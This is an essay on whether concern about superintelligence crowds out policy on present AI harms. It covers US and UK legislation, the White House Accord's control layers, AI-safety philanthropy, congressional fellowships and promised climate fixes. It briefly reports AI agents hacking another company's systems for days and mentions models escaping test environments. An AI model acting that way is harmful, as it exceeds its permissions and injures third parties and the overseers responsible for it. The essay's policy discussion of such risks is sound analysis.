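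California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting, among other things, that it covered models based on their size, regardless of whether anyone was using them for risky decisions. In the month before the veto, he had signed 17 other AI bills on subjects such as deepfakes. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter version of SB 1047, and two weeks after that a law on companion chatbots.

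At about the same time in 2025, Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have limited automated decisions about workers, saying it was too broad. Its sponsors tried again, and he signed a new version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Employers in California may no longer rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone. The bill's return and passage within a year suggests that SB 53 had not exhausted the state's willingness to regulate AI.

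New York followed a similar course. In October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law against manipulative chatbot behaviour towards children, at a time of growing warnings about existential risk, as Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* notes. The state attorney general is now hiring lawyers for a single unit to enforce both that law and the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. The two concerns therefore share a budget, and when the unit investigates a frontier laboratory, it will have fewer lawyers for chatbot cases. Its caseload in a few years would be better evidence of whether one concern displaces the other than any count of statutes.

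### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

The British government changed an institution's priorities much more openly. Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the possibility of people losing control of AI. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

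This is the clearest case of a government dropping a present harm to concentrate on graver dangers, but it is a poor example of superintelligence displacing present harms, because fraud and child abuse images are present harms too. Ministers kept the present and future dangers that police and intelligence services recognise, and dropped discrimination, which had become politically awkward. Three days before the name change, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. Other British regulators still deal with discrimination, so the subject lost a well-funded team of technical experts but not all official attention.

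### The White House Accord and the new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text runs to about a page. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes four layers of control for frontier models: internal monitoring, an internal team to check that it works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems, but not bias, jobs or children.

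The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

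The Accord is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. A company that misses a deadline breaks no new rule, but the law firm Arnold & Porter points out that a company could face action under existing law if it misleads the public or its shareholders about keeping its promises. The Accord can't have displaced a bill by taking up time in Congress, because it took up none. It may still have made legislation seem less necessary, but mainly legislation on the same extreme risks.

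The term "Super Intelligence" can mislead anyone who tries to measure this debate. On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The legal definition is unchanged for now, so the new term covers even a spam filter. The order also told the president's science adviser to propose a new definition within 60 days, but only Congress can put one into law.

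Before the White House began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence," a researcher could roughly measure official interest in superhuman machines by counting the word "superintelligence" in federal documents. That count would now include America.gov, a website with a chatbot that helps people find government services, and a White House technology competition for children. Searches for "artificial intelligence," meanwhile, can miss relevant documents. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) warns that a document that doesn't mention artificial intelligence may simply be using the new name.

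Counting the two terms together would measure interest in AI of every kind, not just superintelligence. Researchers also can't assume that all agencies switched terms on the same day. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some were still writing "AI" in December, even though Trump had called people who use the old term "the enemy". A researcher has to read each document and identify the danger it deals with. This is slow, but the counts of state laws by subject use much the same method.

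### Measures that serve both concerns

Some people have looked for policies that both camps could support. In a 2021 article, *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that people who worry about today's AI and people who worry about superintelligence can support a particular policy for different reasons, without resolving their other disagreements. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Judges, for example, often agree on who should win a case while disagreeing about the deeper principle.

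The open letters of 2023 support this point. *Future Shock*, an article in the Harvard Data Science Review, points out that the letter asking for a pause called for watermarks, which its critics also supported, and for audits and legal liability for harm. Liability is close to the critics' demand that companies answer for their products.

Several measures of this kind now exist, or nearly exist, in both forms:

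| Measure | For a present harm | For an extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | California requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots | Illinois requires yearly audits of frontier models |
| Published safety plans | A Utah bill would have required child-protection plans | The same bill would have required plans for public safety |
| Legal action by states | Eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to children and deception of adults | A few states have sued, or may sue, over AI agents that broke into websites |

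Legal action is the best example. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) explains that states generally bring both kinds of case under broad consumer-protection laws. Those laws existed before anyone had to choose between the two dangers, and lawyers can use them without having an opinion about superintelligence.

Different AI audits require different expertise. Checking whether a chatbot manipulates a lonely twelve-year-old requires an understanding of children, while checking whether a model can help make a virus requires virology. These audits could end up competing for the same budget. Incident reporting is easier to share, because a regulator can use one office and one form for both a failed safety filter and a model that escapes its test environment, if the law covers both.

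Putting both concerns in one bill also has a political drawback. Utah's HB 286 combined the two safety plans with incident reports and a right for whistleblowers to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate. A separate bill might have saved the child-protection plans, since Trump's own order had exempted child safety from his campaign against state laws.

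Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) tried a more abstract way of finding common ground in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They ask how anyone's priorities should change if superintelligence were coming this century, without asking readers to share a political philosophy. Suppose someone gives economic equality an importance X today. Under the special conditions Y of a world approaching superintelligence, that person should give it an importance f<sub>Y</sub>(X), where f might raise the figure, lower it or change what equality means. Two people can start from very different values of X and still learn that both should move in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point.

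They group the resulting criteria under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency includes how much good safety research a policy would produce and whether it would help avoid a disastrous failure of international cooperation. They suggest that governments work harder on existing global problems, partly for practice. By that reasoning, a good pandemic treaty would also count as preparation for superintelligence, which is nearly the opposite of what Carrico feared.

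But the method helps only people who accept its premise. Bostrom and colleagues openly assume that superintelligence will arrive, and someone who thinks this very unlikely has little reason to change policy in the direction they suggest. They also say that avoiding a catastrophe could involve favouring paths that give one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. Few supporters of democratic government would agree to that based on a forecast.

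Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, start from a premise that more people can accept. They chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the human obstacles that slow that change, such as regulation, habit and the way organisations work. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously and ignore the obstacles. They say some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe, do the same. Other people know the obstacles well but use them to defend existing arrangements. The "missing" quadrant, which the three describe as sparsely populated rather than empty, belongs to people who take both seriously.

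Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials and ask how to make them faster. This shifts attention from forecasting AI to work that drug regulators can do. Ordinary health policy also becomes more valuable if AI is powerful, because slow trials would then delay more cures.

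Carrico is hard to place on this chart because it doesn't show what people want politics to achieve. He took the political obstacles very seriously and hardly took superintelligence seriously at all, which puts him among the defenders of existing arrangements, but he wanted those arrangements to change a great deal.

Kapoor and colleagues also want governments to spend more effort on resilience, society's ability to withstand damage and recover. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is safer against an ordinary computer virus, a criminal with a clever AI model or, in the worst case, the model itself. People don't have to agree on which threat is most likely before paying for a backup system. But resilience is little use against a disaster that nobody survives.

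### Where the two agendas conflict

A law can serve both concerns only if it applies to both kinds of machine. SB 53 and the Utah bill set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations during training, which only the largest models reach. A program that sorts job applications needs far less, so even the strictest frontier law doesn't protect an applicant whom the program rejects unfairly. Lowering the threshold would bring in thousands of small firms and make the law harder to pass. Legislators who care about both problems generally need two laws, which again compete for legislative time.

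Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, is the best opportunity for a bargain that sacrifices one concern to the other. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban offered supporters of AI regulation nothing in return. In June 2026 House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that offered them a trade. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of four leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

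Someone who thinks talk of superintelligence displaces ordinary policy would predict a trade much like this one, but few accepted it. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against the freeze. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

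In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could keep their protections for children and their rules for businesses that use AI. The bill would therefore mostly restrict state laws on extreme risk, such as those of California, New York and Illinois, and leave most laws on present harms alone. In November Trahan proposed a change that would let stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte has not signed on to it.

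Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, has suggested that states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while Congress deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He was speaking at a panel described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This split would remove the reason to trade action on everyday harms for action on catastrophic risks, or the reverse. It would also leave extreme risk to a Congress that has passed very little on AI, which may be why Fiefia still plans to bring back his own bill.

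The disagreement over open models is harder to settle by compromise. Anyone can download an open model, change it and run it without the maker's permission. People who worry about the concentration of power often welcome this, because it lets universities, small firms and poorer countries use AI without depending on a few corporations. People who think a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone see the same freedom as the danger. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences that don't depend on restricting access.

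*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies, whose usual harms include inequality. They are right that such measures have drawbacks, but whether the measures are justified depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The EU compromised by excusing open models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. A needless restriction may give a few companies a lead that is very hard to close. But a legislature can still lift the restriction, whereas it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

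## Money and skilled people

GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, became known for recommending malaria nets and similar programmes. After readers repeatedly asked about the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's two directors, responded in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He declined to recommend the institute and suggested that it would probably advance its mission better with less money.

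He thought it would be extraordinarily dangerous to switch on an all-powerful machine, even one built to pursue a "Friendly" goal. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, he would have put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He preferred "tool" AI, which works out the best option and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, to an "agent", which acts on it. He complained that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. He also had doubts about the institute itself, which had few impressive endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

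Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed with many of the complaints, especially those about past competence. But he didn't think tool AI would remove the danger. He argued that agents are more powerful, so somebody will want to build one, and even if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh may build an agent. He was right that people would want to build agents. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company.

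Karnofsky called reducing existential risk a fairly promising cause for donors, but he rejected the argument that the institute deserved money if there was "even a chance" it was right. He noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and Muehlhauser later joined it to work on AI policy. It is now called Coefficient Giving and is by far the largest donor in the field.

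### The value of an ignored problem

The first people to work on a problem can take the easiest and most useful jobs, so they may achieve more than one extra person in a crowded field. Effective altruists, who try to find out where money or work does the most good, often write this as

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1 per cent more effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases the total effort. An extra $1 million is a 10 per cent increase for a field that spends $10 million, but only 0.1 per cent for a field that spends $1 billion. If the two fields' problems are equally important and tractable, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

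Lead poisoning is a good example that has nothing to do with computers. By one estimate it kills 3.5 million people a year, yet philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it, about $3 or $4 per death, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). Researchers in Bangladesh traced much of the exposure to spices. The government then banned adulterated turmeric, and lead levels in the blood samples tested fell by about 30 per cent.

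The obvious objection is that every eccentric cause is neglected. Nobody works on goofog, Carrico's invented jungle poison, so by this formula the first dollar spent on it would be infinitely valuable. A field may also be empty because sensible people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Neglect can only strengthen an existing case for a cause. The evidence that the problem is real and that people can do something about it has to come from elsewhere, as the probabilities in the decision rule did. Karnofsky similarly said that being the only group working on a cause is no reason to fund that group. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for a better recipient.

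Coefficient Giving defends its early grants by pointing to their results. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme in AI safety. The first class had five fellows. MATS now runs several classes a year, each with around 100 fellows, and says that more than 80 per cent of its former students work full-time in the field. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) tells this story alongside a similar one about early grants to campaigners for more housing. These are good examples, but a fair test would also count the early grants that came to nothing, because a donor naturally remembers its successes. Karnofsky had warned in 2012 against judging an organisation's prospects by looking at the organisations that became well known.

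The argument from neglectedness weakens as donors act on it. If the whole field spent $1 million in 2009, roughly twice the Singularity Institute's budget, it will spend about 1,850 times as much in 2026. Judged on neglectedness alone, an extra dollar would then be worth about 1,850 times less. But the problem has also become more tractable, because researchers can now experiment on real systems, as Karnofsky wanted. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but donors can no longer defend a grant to AI safety on the grounds that nobody else is paying.

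### What the same donors give to health

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 private funders. Its figures add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, although it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. By its own figures, it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

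Those donors also fund bed nets, so if they would otherwise have spent the money on nets, the loss to health would be easy to see. But their giving to health has also risen sharply. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving announced that it was raising that year's contribution to GiveWell's programmes from $175 million to $1 billion. It also announced its largest grant ever, $212 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest grant for AI safety is $160 million.

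Both budgets could grow because the donors had more money and expected more to come. But each dollar spent on AI safety could have bought bed nets instead, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, admits that the organization still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between causes. Coefficient Giving says it will now fund health work that adds a year of healthy life for $100. At that price, $1.85 billion would buy 18.5 million healthy years, which is a lot to give up for research that might not work.

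The true figure would be lower, because the cheapest opportunities run out. GiveWell has already relaxed its cost-effectiveness standard this year, and Coefficient Giving wonders in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) whether the field has enough fundable plans and enough leaders to carry them out. The money would not all have gone to health, either. Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give $64 million in 2026, was already supporting the Singularity Institute in 2011 and might well have spent the money on some other danger from technology. But the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million, does run a programme on curing diseases.

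Belief in powerful AI has in one respect sped up giving to the poor. Coefficient Giving sees a reason to spend its health money sooner because it expects that AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that fewer people will need this kind of help later. It calls this a secondary reason, after its hope of having more money in future, and describes the increase as a one-off surge. Spending a fixed sum faster leaves less for later, so some future patients will lose out if AI doesn't bring this wealth.

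### If the whole sum moved

GiveWell reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and expects about $1 billion for 2026 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). The table compares these grants with two large American public budgets, using rounded figures from the early 2020s. It also shows how much each would grow if it received all $1.85 billion of the private AI safety money expected in 2026.

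| Budget | Yearly size | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's grants | $1 billion | 185% |
| Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health programmes | $1.9 trillion | 0.1% |
| Public schools | $900 billion | 0.2% |

The schools would get less than $40 more per pupil. Manifund leaves out most of what governments and AI companies themselves spend on safety, but even a true total ten times as large would be only about 2 per cent of the school budget.

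The answers differ so much because a charity and a state get their money in different ways. Coefficient Giving has a limited sum to divide each year, so more for one cause can mean less for another. A state collects taxes and decides by vote how to spend them. Moskovitz's grants don't pass through the education department, and if he stopped making them, no school would automatically receive the money. The private sums would matter to Carrico's argument about public policy only if they changed what the state does.

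If donors abandoned policy campaigns for AI, the public could lose far more than the grants themselves, because a small grant for campaigning can move a large amount of public money. One of Coefficient Giving's grantees helped to organise 95 European charities that asked the European Commission to raise a budget framework from €110 billion to €200 billion for 2028–2034. The Commission put the higher figure in its draft, though governments still have to agree. Coefficient Giving has so far kept funding such campaigns, along with work on clean air and housing.

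### The charge of a Trojan horse

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, thinks the diversion was deliberate. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), she calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She says newcomers first hear about malaria and poverty, and those who become more involved are told that the best way to help people is to protect the far future from AI and engineered diseases.

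She traces this to a change of strategy around 2002, when Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their libertarian image and talk about safety and fairness. Some transhumanists already presented their projects as charity. The Singularity Institute asked that year whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else, and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to cure ageing, argued in 2006 that his cause would add more healthy years than feeding the starving. Bostrom calculated in a 2003 paper that settling nearby galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10<sup>29</sup> extra human lives, but argued that avoiding extinction mattered even more than speed.

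Like Carrico, Gleiberman concludes that speculative dangers redirect policymakers' limited attention and the limited money of governments and donors. Her method is also similar to his. She shows that the same people and ideas appear in both movements, but she does not show that a particular health programme lost its funding.

Effective altruists usually answer that they changed their priorities openly, because they followed an argument about how to help the most people. Gleiberman's evidence partly supports them, since she quotes much of the case for the far future from the movement's public websites. They also say that AI could kill people who are alive today, so people can worry about it without sharing Bostrom's hopes for the galaxies.

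The funding history doesn't fully support either side. In 2012 GiveWell, which Gleiberman calls the movement's flagship charity evaluator, turned down the transhumanists' own institute, which counts against the view that the movement was a Trojan horse for transhumanism. But the donor that grew out of GiveWell now expects to give over $1 billion to AI safety in a year. Berger, who spent most of his career there on health and ordinary policy, writes that he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' AI work but changed his mind because AI kept improving faster than he expected.

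### People are scarcer than money

Donors can double a budget in a year, but it takes much longer to train someone who understands both AI and legislation, and that person can only do one full-time job. Coefficient Giving says AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its grants.

What these people would otherwise do depends on their skills. Berger says that some of the people he tries to recruit are also considering safety jobs at AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. If they turned down AI safety altogether, most would probably build AI rather than go into a field such as health care. Policy experts can move between subjects more easily. Caleb Watney helped found a think tank that works on science funding and immigration and now leads Coefficient Giving's AI policy work in Washington,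 so he did leave ordinary policy for AI.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 with a grant of nearly $3 million. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest.

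Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it funded many people who didn't share its worries about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs. Politico found an August 2022 document that slightly weakens this answer. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, though they needn't hold any particular worldview.

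AI companies were paying for staff too. Bordelon (2023) reported in the Politico article *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 per cent of the money for six more AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which ran the programme, had placed more than 270 other scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies that year, so most of the experts it sent to Washington were not there for AI.

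Horizon has grown since then. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and by late 2025 it had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. One fellow supported export controls on advanced chips, and another studied how such controls might reduce risks from AI and biology. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which makes the case for donating to Horizon, says that everyone who completed the fellowship has stayed in policy or public service. In summer 2026 the fellowship was recruiting for posts starting in 2027.

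None of this shows that Congress dropped another subject because of the fellows. Venkatasubramanian's fear that Congress would soon lose interest in AI was mistaken, since members were still arguing over the FRONTIER Act in November 2026. A senator who takes a free fellow doesn't have to dismiss a health adviser, so any loss to other subjects comes from the senator's own time and from the work the fellow would otherwise have done. These accounts give the earlier careers of only a few fellows. One came straight from OpenAI and another was a data scientist, and it isn't obvious that either would otherwise have worked on a subject such as schools.

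Congress created much of the shortage. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and its staff budgets have been tight since. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, founded a separate fellowship called TechCongress because nobody in the building could answer his questions about a computer-security bill. He told Bordelon that health care was decently represented among congressional staff, but technology was not. Two-thirds of his fellows want to stay in Congress when their funding ends, but fewer than a third can.

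## Promised technology in place of health, education and energy policy

A minister who expects a machine to solve a problem in ten years may do less about that problem today, even without funding the machine's builders. Hope for superintelligence can therefore harm ordinary policy without any spending, whereas fear of it does harm only when people spend time or money on it.

### From a promise to a loss

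Four things have to happen before a promise costs the public anything, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | What would show that it happened |
|---|---|
| Someone with influence promises that a technology will solve a problem | A dated statement that names the technology and the problem |
| People who believe the promise feel less need to act now | Experiments, or polls from before and after the promise |
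| A government postpones spending or rules because of it | Official reasons or internal papers that cite the promise, or a similar government that ignored the promise and acted sooner |
| The technology comes late or never, and the delay does harm | An estimate of the damage, set against what the government saved |

Critics of the AI industry often document that a technology was promised, but assume that the promise led the government to drop a policy. The government's motive is the hardest part to prove, because a government can use the promise as an excuse to drop a policy that it dislikes for other reasons and would have dropped anyway.

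Waiting is sometimes sensible, of course. It pays when

p × s > h

Here p is the probability that the technology arrives on time, s is what the government would save by using it instead of acting now, and h is the harm that the wait causes. As an invented example, suppose that cleaning up a pollutant costs $100 billion today and would cost $10 billion with a promised invention, and that ten years of waiting would cause $40 billion of damage. Then s is $90 billion and h is $40 billion, so the government should wait only if it thinks the invention has a better than 44 per cent chance of arriving on time.

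In the earlier hypothetical example, a 2 per cent chance of an AI disaster was enough to justify some research. A slim chance that an invention will solve a problem is a much worse reason to delay a remedy that already works, because the damage from waiting is certain. A government can also usually pay for research on the invention and start cleaning up at the same time.

### Thirty years of promises about the climate

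Carrico's 2013 essay lists promises of this kind: nuclear power would be too cheap to meter, offices would do without paper, and automation would give everyone more leisure. He also quoted the head of Exxon Mobil, who had called climate change "an engineering problem" with "an engineering solution". The list is selective, since it leaves out vaccines and other promises that came true, and it doesn't show that anybody put off a decision because of these promises.

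In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson of Lancaster University traced climate policy from the late 1980s to about 2019. They found that governments kept changing how they expressed their goal, while new technologies kept appearing that would make the goal cheaper to reach.

| Goal and summit | Technology promised | What came of it |
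|---|---|---|
| Stable levels of greenhouse gases (Rio, 1992) | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests that absorb carbon | Britain's nuclear revival produced one more plant |
| Percentage cuts in emissions (Kyoto, 1997) | Switching fuels, efficiency, carbon capture at power stations | Some countries moved to gas; carbon capture got little further than research facilities |
| A limit on carbon dioxide in the air (Copenhagen, 2009) | Carbon capture on a large scale | Almost nothing |
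| A budget for total emissions (Durban and Doha, 2011–12) | Burning plants for energy and burying the carbon | Almost nothing |
| A limit on warming (Paris, 2015) | More ways of taking carbon out of the air | Still unproven when they wrote |

Carbon capture means trapping the carbon dioxide from a chimney and storing it underground. If a power station with carbon capture burns wood or another crop, the plants took carbon out of the air as they grew, so in principle the station removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere as it runs.

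Computer models helped these promises to spread. Researchers ask a model for the cheapest way to meet a climate target, and the model counts a cost for less the later it falls. Suppose that preventing a tonne of emissions costs $50 today, while removing a tonne from the air in forty years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the later cost counts as

200 ÷ 1.05<sup>40</sup> ≈ $28

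The model's solution is therefore to emit the tonne and remove it afterwards. (These numbers are also invented.) If nobody builds the removal machine, the tonne stays in the air. McLaren and Markusson describe how each technology entered the models as a way to save money and, after more years of delay, became necessary for the models to meet the target.

They think this reduced the urgency of measures that were costly and unpopular but that people understood and had tested. They don't say that anyone planned it. Scientists often made the promises in good faith, and politicians liked them because they required nothing immediately. In the most concrete example, companies could describe a new coal or gas power plant as "ready" for carbon capture, which made it easier to go on building such plants, although the capture equipment was hardly ever added.

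This is the best-documented parallel to the claim about superintelligence, but it has some gaps. The national examples are mainly British. McLaren and Markusson also say that the promises were as much a product of politics as an influence on it, so governments that found emission cuts too expensive might have delayed them without any promise. One promise was also kept, as the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s, partly because Germany, China and other countries bought them in large numbers while they were still expensive. Those governments believed in the technology and acted straight away.

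A promise that AI will solve climate change is harder to check than one about carbon capture. Engineers could describe a capture plant and estimate its cost, but the promise about AI doesn't specify what the solution would be.

### Does hope make people do less?

Psychologists have tested this with other technologies. *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (Campbell-Arvai et al., 2017) reports an online experiment with 984 American adults. Those who read about machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air came to see climate change as less of a threat, and people who saw less of a threat gave less support to policies that cut emissions. The effect was indirect, and other reactions partly cancelled it among some participants. Reading about planting trees didn't have this effect.

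Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) got the opposite result in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*. They told some of their German participants that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet, and gave everyone the chance to pay for carbon offsets. People who had heard about the spraying spent more, apparently because it frightened them.

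A promised technological fix may make people relax if it sounds harmless and worry more if it sounds dangerous. Superintelligence could have either effect, since the same executives have described it as both a cure for disease and a possible cause of extinction. The Zurich experiments can't show which, because their published results don't cover support for cutting emissions or paying for hospitals.

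### What AI leaders have said about the climate

In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that "astounding triumphs" would eventually become commonplace. Capital Brief quotes him as listing "fixing the climate" among them, along with a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. Earlier that year, according to MIT Sloan, he had said that using 1 per cent of the world's electricity to train AI would be "a massive win" if the AI helped people find carbon-free energy or better carbon capture.

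Altman's arithmetic is reasonable. Electricity accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the carbon dioxide from the world's energy use, so 1 per cent of that electricity accounts for about 0.4 per cent. An AI that cut emissions by even 1 per cent would more than offset that. But the argument depends on AI achieving such a cut, and Altman gave no probability for it.

Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, said in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", ITPro reported. This comes close to using a future technology as a reason to relax a current rule. If the goals will be missed anyway, dropping them does less harm, and a bet on AI looks better. But Schmidt compared betting on AI only with limiting it, and a government has other choices. It can let companies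 build data centres and require them to use clean power.

In the autumn of 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the New York Times that the world would burn much more fossil fuel in four or five years' time, and that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) points out that he was vague about the method, which could be solar, nuclear or hydroelectric power, "you name it". The article compares him to the economist William Nordhaus, whose models discounted the future heavily because later generations would be richer and could afford the damage. The comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus, who wanted governments to tax carbon immediately and raise the tax over time.

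Over about four years, emissions rose by 48 per cent at Google and 29 per cent at Microsoft. Elsayed-Ali (2025) contrasts these increases with the promises made by Altman and Schmidt.

### Would a superintelligence be any use?

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* considers the strategy of making climate change worse now in the hope that a superintelligence will fix it. Intelligence comes in many kinds, so a machine could be brilliant at some tasks and useless at those needed to address climate change. A machine with every kind of intelligence might need so much computing power and time that its answer would come too late. To be useful, it would have to understand human problems well enough to ignore most of the information it had. Enthusiasts rarely explain how greater intelligence would lower emissions.

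Part of this case is out of date because it relies on the surprising weaknesses of AI systems from the early 2020s. AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But unlike a proof, which is finished once someone checks it, a better battery still needs factories, planning permission, a connection to the electricity grid and funding.

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo took the opposite starting point and assumed that the machine works. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines superintelligent machines that do exactly what their owners want, in an economy where governments hardly interfere with markets. The firms that grow fastest are those that keep the most of what they earn:

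retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Firms that keep less fall behind, so firms that maximise the left-hand side come to dominate the economy. The machines help them produce more from each barrel of oil or tonne of copper, but the equation gives them no reason to use less oil or copper in total. If a machine halves the energy that a product needs and the firm then sells three times as many, energy use goes up by half, which economists call a rebound effect. Pueyo expects an extreme version of it to damage the living world on a large scale. Even nuclear fusion would eventually reach a limit, because the waste heat from using enough of it would warm the planet.

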